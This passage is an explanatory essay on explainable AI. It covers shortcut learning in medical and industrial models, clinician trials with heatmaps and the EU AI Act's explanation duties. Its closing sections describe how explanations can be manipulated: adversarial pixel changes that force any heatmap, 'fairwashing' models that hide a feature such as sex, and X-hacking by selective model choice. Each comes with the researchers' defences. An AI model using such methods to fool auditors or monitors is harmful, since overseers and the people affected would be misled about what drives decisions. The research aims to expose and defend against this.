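The softmin is roughly the smallest of these distances. The researchers kept five product types on which the detector did well, with an average F1 score of 0.92 (F1 combines missed defects and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). They added a step that converts each image into coarse and fine patterns and back. This doesn't change the detector's score, but it lets LRP divide that score among the patterns. Part of the detector's score came from fine detail, such as wood grain or single toothbrush bristles, which usually has nothing to do with a defect.

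To test this, the researchers replaced the software that shrinks the images with a better version that also smooths them, and the share of missed defects rose from 4% to 26%. Smoothing had removed fine noise that contributed to every score, so many defective products no longer triggered an alarm. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more advanced detector, also fell, from 0.92 to 0.85. Blurring all images before training largely solved the problem, with F1 scores of 0.93 for D2Neighbors and 0.96 for PatchCore under the new conditions.

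### Why later models inherit the flaw

The COVID classifier computed its answer as

$$g(x) = \sum_k w_k\,\Phi_k(x) + \theta$$

where developers train only the weights $w_k$ and the constant $\theta$. The classifier never sees the X-ray, only $\Phi(x)$. If the foundation model gives a healthy and a diseased lung the same numbers, no choice of weights can tell them apart, and this holds for every classifier that someone builds on that representation.

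An irrelevant feature that the representation exaggerates is less of a problem, because a classifier can learn to ignore it if it doesn't help on the training data. CLIP's sensitivity to text caused errors in the truck task because the logo was correlated with one class. Every model built on the representation therefore inherits the risk, but whether it makes errors also depends on its own training data.

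BIFOLD's *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models* describes foundation models as a "single point of failure". In it, Müller calls the effect in unsupervised learning "a cause for concern" and explainable AI "an effective way to detect and address this". Kauffmann and colleagues recommend repairing the foundation model itself, since otherwise developers must repeat the repair for each new task. They concede that a known flaw may persist for a while because retraining is expensive.

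### Independent audits of COVID and Alzheimer's models

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee at the University of Washington had already found shortcuts in COVID models early in the pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020), they rebuilt the kind of network that many teams were publishing and trained it on X-rays from the same NIH and GitHub collections. Its predictive performance halved on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. Simpler networks generalised no better.

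Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted arrows or the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The researchers then swapped these letters between an X-ray with COVID and one without. The network's odds of COVID for the healthy patient rose by a factor of about a million, a larger increase than almost any of 1,000 random patch swaps produced. The test used only one pair of images, but it shows directly that the letters can change the network's output.

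The published version appeared in 2021. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, Janizek says that better data had a large effect, while changing the network's design had little. He and DeGrave recommend that every participating hospital collect X-rays from patients with and without COVID.

The Alzheimer's case is harder to judge. Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025), in *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, used 990 brain scans from 159 patients and 990 from 201 people without the disease, matched by age and sex. Removing the skull from the scans before training, a common step, raised the networks' average accuracy from 71% to 82%, and LRP heatmaps concentrated on the outline of the brain. When the team reduced the scans to pure black and white, which removed the texture of the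 tissue, accuracy without the skull was still between 78% and 82%.

The researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, but the label is debatable. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and doctors already use brain volume as a marker, so the outline of a brain, unlike the horse tag, can contain real information about the disease. The narrower worry is that the outline partly depends on the software that removed the skull, so a network might fail when a hospital uses different software. A heatmap that highlights the outline cannot separate the effect of the disease from that of the software.

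### Counting immune cells in tumours

Müller's work with Frederick Klauschen, a pathologist then at the Charité hospital in Berlin, shows how an explanation can help a doctor under good conditions. According to Berlin University Alliance's *Machine learning in medicine must be comprehensible and replicable* (2019), the work began when Müller declined to pass on information to a researcher on Klauschen's team and proposed a joint project instead, because he thought such questions required close cooperation.

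One aim was to count lymphocytes, a type of immune cell, in images of tumour tissue. In breast cancer and some other tumours, their number affects the patient's prognosis. Pathologists could estimate it, which is imprecise, or count the cells by hand, which takes too long for daily work. The Berlin system counts them and uses LRP to mark the parts of the image that contributed to the result. By 2019 it could produce a heatmap within seconds, and the team was developing a prototype for clinics. Klauschen said that "the ability to explain results is indispensable in medicine". Müller said LRP let users verify the calculation.

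This works well because a pathologist can recognise a lymphocyte, and so can see when the heatmap marks something else and the count is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in pathology*, a 2024 review by Klauschen, Dippel, Müller and colleagues, discusses more ambitious uses, including estimating a patient's prognosis from tissue and molecular data. A doctor has much less to check a prognosis against, since nobody can see from a highlighted patch whether a patient will live longer. Jonas Dippel and Lukas Ruff, who both co-wrote the review, also list an affiliation in the 2025 study with Aignostics, a Berlin company that develops AI for pathology.

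### Whether tests at other hospitals are enough

One objection to Müller's demand is that developers can find shortcuts by testing a model on data from other hospitals, as happened with the X-rays from Valencia. Such a test also measures how often the model fails, which a heatmap cannot do.

But some shortcuts work at other hospitals too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from new hospitals. If COVID is more common among men at both the original and the new hospital, a network can use sex as a cue and do well on tests at both. They therefore conclude that explainable AI should be a prerequisite for clinical use. Their own audit combined heatmaps, tests at other hospitals and edited images, and the edited images gave the most direct evidence of what the network used.

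Developers can also test the data before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes detectors that each look for one suspected cue, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detector can separate COVID from COVID-free images, the cue is a possible shortcut. The detectors found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a public collection that computer scientists had assembled, but not in three that medical professionals had curated. The method doesn't require explaining a model, but somebody has to suspect the cue first.

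### What explanations do for doctors

Explanations for doctors have a weaker record. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 US clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, they were right 73.0% of the time. The researchers then showed them predictions from a standard model and from deliberately biased ones, and randomly assigned about half of them to see heatmaps as well:

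| AI advice | Change without heatmaps | Change with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, but some clinicians still accepted the diagnosis. The heatmaps reduced the harm from biased models by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial does not rule out a moderate benefit, but even a 7.2-point reduction would not offset the harm.

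Later studies have had mixed results. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies, most with ten or fewer clinicians. In one of the larger studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and heatmaps. The improvement from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. In another, 45 physicians in an emergency department received AI predictions with heatmaps during real work and did not change their diagnoses.

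Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam warned in 2021, in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, that such explanations can give false reassurance. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, and the doctor fills in the reason, usually a sensible one. They recommend thorough testing instead. The review offers some support for their view. Explanations increased trust in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, but only six studies directly tested whether explanations protect doctors from wrong advice. Two found that they did, and both used explanations designed to slow doctors down or present opposing arguments. In another, clinicians followed the AI's advice in 86% of cases, even when it was deliberately wrong.

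Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even when it comes with no explanation, so removing heatmaps would not remove the problem. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment in which very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the supposed AI suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

The best defence of Müller is that his argument concerns checks before deployment. A developer can compare thousands of heatmaps and edit images to test a suspicion, while a doctor sees one patient at a time and has to decide. If bone density stood out in many cases of supposed pneumonia, a developer would have good reason to investigate. But defending him this way means giving up part of what he and Samek promised in 2019, when they wrote that a doctor could use an explanation to verify a decision. The evidence supports that promise best for tasks like counting cells, where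 the doctor can see the right answer.

### Readable models instead of explained black boxes

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that developers should build models people can read directly for important decisions, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model completely, since otherwise it could replace the model. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate.

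Her case is strongest where every input has a meaning, such as age or a blood value. Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself. The COVID classifier built on PubMedCLIP was linear, a type of model people can normally read, but its inputs were the foundation model's opaque numbers, and the researchers located the flaw there. Anyone who wants to use a foundation model still needs a way to inspect it.

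Some readable models do work on images. ProtoPNet classifies an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples, and concept bottleneck models first predict features a doctor would recognise, then base the diagnosis on those. Ud Din and colleagues include a concept-based system for pregnancy ultrasound, which researchers tested with 46 clinicians at six hospitals. The clinicians found its outlines of body structures useful in 72.4% of cases. But in a study of ProtoPNet, the explanations increased doctors' confidence both when the model was right and when it was wrong, so readability alone does not protect doctors from bad advice.

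## Explanations and the EU AI Act

EU law already requires explanations for some uses of AI. The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, places its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems, which include many medical devices, as well as software for hiring, lending and policing. A 2025 BIFOLD article cites the Act's transparency rules and a "Right to Explanation" in EU data protection law as a sign of how far explainable AI has come. The article quotes Samek, not Müller, whose own remarks on regulation are more general.

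### What Müller has said about regulation

In Leopoldina's 2025 *Interview “Between the poles of depth of analysis and speed of reaction”*, the interviewer reminded Müller that lawmakers had almost finished the Act when ChatGPT appeared and then had to revise it. Müller compared the problem to cybersecurity, saying that people would laugh at anyone who claimed to have solved cybersecurity for good, and added that "you always have to adapt to new circumstances". He neither supported nor criticised the Act in this answer, and he didn't mention explanations.

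In an April 2020 interview, Duppé's *The Berlin Institute for Foundations of Learning and Data BIFOLD*, Müller called for new rules to win back some privacy but warned against killing the "wonderfully delicate plant" of young companies. He also called Clever Hans models highly dangerous and said transparency was important "so that engineers can improve their models". Much of the law, however, concerns what companies owe to users and to the people a decision affects.

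The nearest thing to a legislative proposal is *Privatheit in Zeiten der Digitalisierung* (2018), a joint report by three German academy bodies, including Leopoldina. Müller led its 22-member working group, which called for new ways to check algorithms that could harm legally protected interests and suggested certification, audits and monitoring. The group also wrote that techniques for checking and explaining such systems already existed and that the law could regulate their use. The wording is the whole group's, so it can't be treated as Müller's personal view.

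In *AI Expert Prof. Müller on XAI*, Fähndrich, Povalej and colleagues (2022) interviewed Müller about explainable AI in digital forensics and the ethics of AI in law enforcement. The Act covers part of this field too, since it classes AI that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence as high-risk.

### What the law requires, and from when

The AI Act has three main provisions on explanation, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has a related one. Under the Act, a deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system.

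| Provision | Who benefits | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | The deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the system's output and use it properly |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing the system | The means to notice anomalies, avoid over-reliance, and override or stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects | A clear explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |
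| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A person subject to an automated decision | Meaningful information about the logic involved |

The EU Court of Justice clarified the GDPR right in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had actually used her data to reach its result. It said that a complicated formula would not meet this requirement, but that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the outcome. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation.

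The duties in Articles 13 and 14 do not apply yet. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, and the EU did so through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those for hiring or credit assessment. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products covered by other EU safety laws, which include medical devices, according to National Law Review.

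It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 is in another chapter, so the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026 may still hold for it. But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed sections, so it is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027.

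Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay. If a provider follows an official EU standard, its system is presumed to meet the corresponding duty. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which the parliament's researchers updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 only one standard had appeared, on quality management, so companies still had no official standard for making outputs interpretable.

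### A test of the model and an account of one decision

Müller asks developers to look for Clever Hans strategies before they release a model, whereas Article 86 gives a person an explanation of a single decision after it is made. A deployer can meet this requirement even if the model is flawed. For example, if a lender's model marks applicants down because of their postcode, the lender could tell each of them so, truthfully and clearly, while the model continued to use the postcode. The duty to explain also applies when a model has no hidden flaw.

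The right also has a gap in medicine, the field that concerns Müller most. Article 86 covers the stand-alone systems listed in Annex III of the Act. These include emergency triage systems, but not diagnostic software that counts as high-risk only because it is a medical device. If such software misread a patient's X-ray, the patient would have no claim under this article. The GDPR right would seldom help either, because it applies to automated decisions and a doctor normally makes the diagnosis.

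The rules closest to Müller's demand are elsewhere in the Act. Providers of high-risk systems must test them before release, examine their data for biases that could affect health or safety, and account for the setting in which people will use them. A provider that followed these rules carefully might have noticed that its COVID X-rays came from different hospitals than its healthy ones. Yet none of these rules requires anyone to examine which features the model relies on, so a provider could try to comply with tests on outside data alone.

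A heatmap would be most useful for Articles 13 and 14. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools that can help the overseer read an output correctly, and a heatmap that highlights a scanner label gives the overseer a reason to stop and check. But the same article requires overseers to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much, and heatmaps did little to protect clinicians from wrong advice.

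A heatmap is a poor fit for Article 86 and the GDPR because it doesn't describe the system's role in the decision or show what would have changed the result, which is the question the court suggested. In an invented example, a credit score is 70 minus 2 points for every €1,000 of debt, and the lender requires 50. An applicant with debts of €15,000 scores 40. An LRP-style explanation would attribute −30 points to the debt, but the applicant wants to know that €5,000 less debt would have been enough. Anyone can work out the second answer from the first when the formula is this simple, but not when the system is a neural network, because the contributions describe the present input and may change as soon as it does.

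*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports interviews with experts in AI and certification. The experts considered explanations useful for exposing biases and failures during development, but expected them to matter less in certification, which needs complete and correct information about a system. Samek makes a similar point in the BIFOLD article by comparing neural networks to an Airbus A340-600. Engineers have to document the function and reliability of the aircraft's more than four million parts, but the function of most individual neurons in a network remains unknown.

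### How a small change to a picture produces any heatmap

The heatmap errors described so far were accidental. Müller has also co-written two papers on deliberate deception, which cast some doubt on the 2018 report's confidence that the tools for checking algorithms already existed.

In 2019, Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski, Müller and colleagues showed in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* that an attacker can change a picture almost invisibly so that the network gives the same answer but the heatmap shows whatever the attacker likes. In one example, the heatmap of a dog picture displayed a sentence saying that the explanation was manipulated. The attack worked on all six explanation methods they tried, including LRP.

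The attacker starts with a picture $x$ and a desired heatmap $h^t$, then adjusts the pixels step by step to find an altered picture $x'$ that makes this quantity small:

$$\lVert h(x') - h^t \rVert^2 + \gamma\, \lVert g(x') - g(x) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the heatmap and $g$ is the network's output. The first term pulls the heatmap towards the target, and the second, weighted by $\gamma$, keeps the output where it was. The attacker must also keep the pixel changes too small to see.

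The geometric reason is easiest to see for explanations based on the gradient, which shows how strongly the output responds to each pixel. All inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If the surface bends sharply, a short step along it leaves the output alone and swings the gradient round. Let $n(x)$ be the direction of the gradient, $d(x,x')$ the distance along the surface and $\lambda_{\max}$ its strongest curvature between the two inputs. Then

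$$\lVert n(x) - n(x') \rVert \le |\lambda_{\max}|\; d(x,x')$$

The more sharply a curve bends, the more a small step along it turns the perpendicular. A step of 0.1 along a circle turns the perpendicular by about 0.6 degrees if the radius is 10, but by about 57 degrees if the radius is 0.1. Common networks have very sharp bends because their neurons switch on abruptly.

The proposed defence is to round off these bends. Instead of the abrupt switch, each neuron uses

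$$\frac{1}{\beta}\ln\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

where $z$ is the neuron's summed input. A smaller $\beta$ gives a gentler curve and a lower limit on how far the explanation can swing. This made explanations much harder to manipulate. But if developers smooth the network only to compute the heatmap, they are explaining a slightly different network from the one in use. In a later paper, *Towards robust explanations for deep neural networks* (2022), Dombrowski, Müller and colleagues also changed the training itself, for example by penalising large weights or sharp curvature.

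### How a developer can hide a feature

A dishonest developer can avoid the work of changing pictures one at a time by altering the model instead. In *Fairwashing explanations with off-manifold detergent* (2020), Christopher Anders and colleagues, again including Müller, showed that for any classifier someone can build another that behaves the same on the data but has completely different explanations. They call the common hope that explanations can prove a system decides sensibly and fairly "presently unfounded".

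The trick relies on regularities in the data, as an invented example with three inputs shows. A lender records an applicant's sex as $x_1$ and income as $x_3$. It also stores a customer code $x_2$ that happens to equal $x_1$ in every record. The original model is $g$, and the developer replaces it with $\tilde g$:

$$g(x) = 2x_1 + x_3$$

$$\tilde g(x) = g(x) - 2(x_1 - x_2) = 2x_2 + x_3$$

Since $x_1 - x_2$ is zero for every applicant, the two models give each applicant the same score as each other. But the gradient of the first is (2, 0, 1) and that of the second is (0, 2, 1), so the second explanation gives sex no weight, even though sex still affects the score just as much through the code. The explanation of $\tilde g$ correctly describes how the formula would respond if sex changed and the code did not, but this never happens in the data.

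A developer has far more freedom to do this with images. A photograph has many thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs make up only a tiny part of all possible pixel patterns. The model's outputs on real pictures determine how it responds to realistic changes but not how it responds to other changes, and those other responses can dominate a heatmap.

Anders and colleagues therefore proposed discarding the part of an explanation that points away from the data. In the example, realistic changes always move $x_1$ and $x_2$ together. Projecting either gradient onto these changes gives (1, 1, 1), so the two models get the same explanation, and sex appears in it again. An auditor has to estimate from examples which changes are realistic. With few examples, that estimate may be poor, and the explanation could still be partly deceptive.

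### Choosing the model with the best excuse

A developer may be able to get the explanation they want without manipulating anything. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) call this X-hacking, by analogy with p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that gives a significant result. According to DFKI's *ICML 2025* (2025), models that predict almost equally well can differ drastically in which features they treat as important. A developer can train many such models and present the one whose explanation suits their story, or use software that automates model building (AutoML) to search for one directly.

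This is harder to prove than the lender's trick, because the chosen model may be genuine and its explanation accurate. The missing information about the other models misleads people. Suppose that 190 of 200 equally good models rely heavily on a patient's insurance status and a company submits one of the other ten. The choice may even be an improvement if the company will actually use that model, but it is deceptive if a researcher uses the model to argue that insurance status has no bearing on the disease.

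DFKI's team recommends showing how explanations vary across all the acceptable models, which would make those ten stand out. They also want researchers to document every model, data preparation step and measure they tried. The team proposes these as honest scientific practice and deliberately offers no technical controls, so a company that wants to mislead a regulator could leave the other 190 models out of the record.

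### What a regulator can check

A regulator who accepts a company's heatmaps as proof lets the company choose the pictures, the explanation method and the model. For most stand-alone systems in Annex III, the problem begins earlier, because the Act lets providers assess their own compliance. However, the authorities can demand the training and test data and, under stricter conditions, the source code. With these, they can compute explanations independently, using pictures the company has never seen and the version of the model in use.

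Even then, the test that worked for the horse tag can mislead. If an inspector changes only the applicant's sex in the lender's records, $\tilde g$ gives the same score and seems fair. The inspector must also change the customer code, which requires knowing that the two are linked. It is safer to compare the scores of real men and women with similar incomes. The altered model has to give the same scores as the original on real data, so the difference between the groups remains visible whatever the explanation shows.

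A company's explanation of its own model deserves less weight when it shows no flaw than when it reveals one, because the company has a motive to hide flaws and hardly any to invent them. A heatmap that suggests a flaw still needs a follow-up test, because heatmaps sometimes highlight features that the model ignores. The standards still in development could require such tests, along with a record of the models the company rejected.
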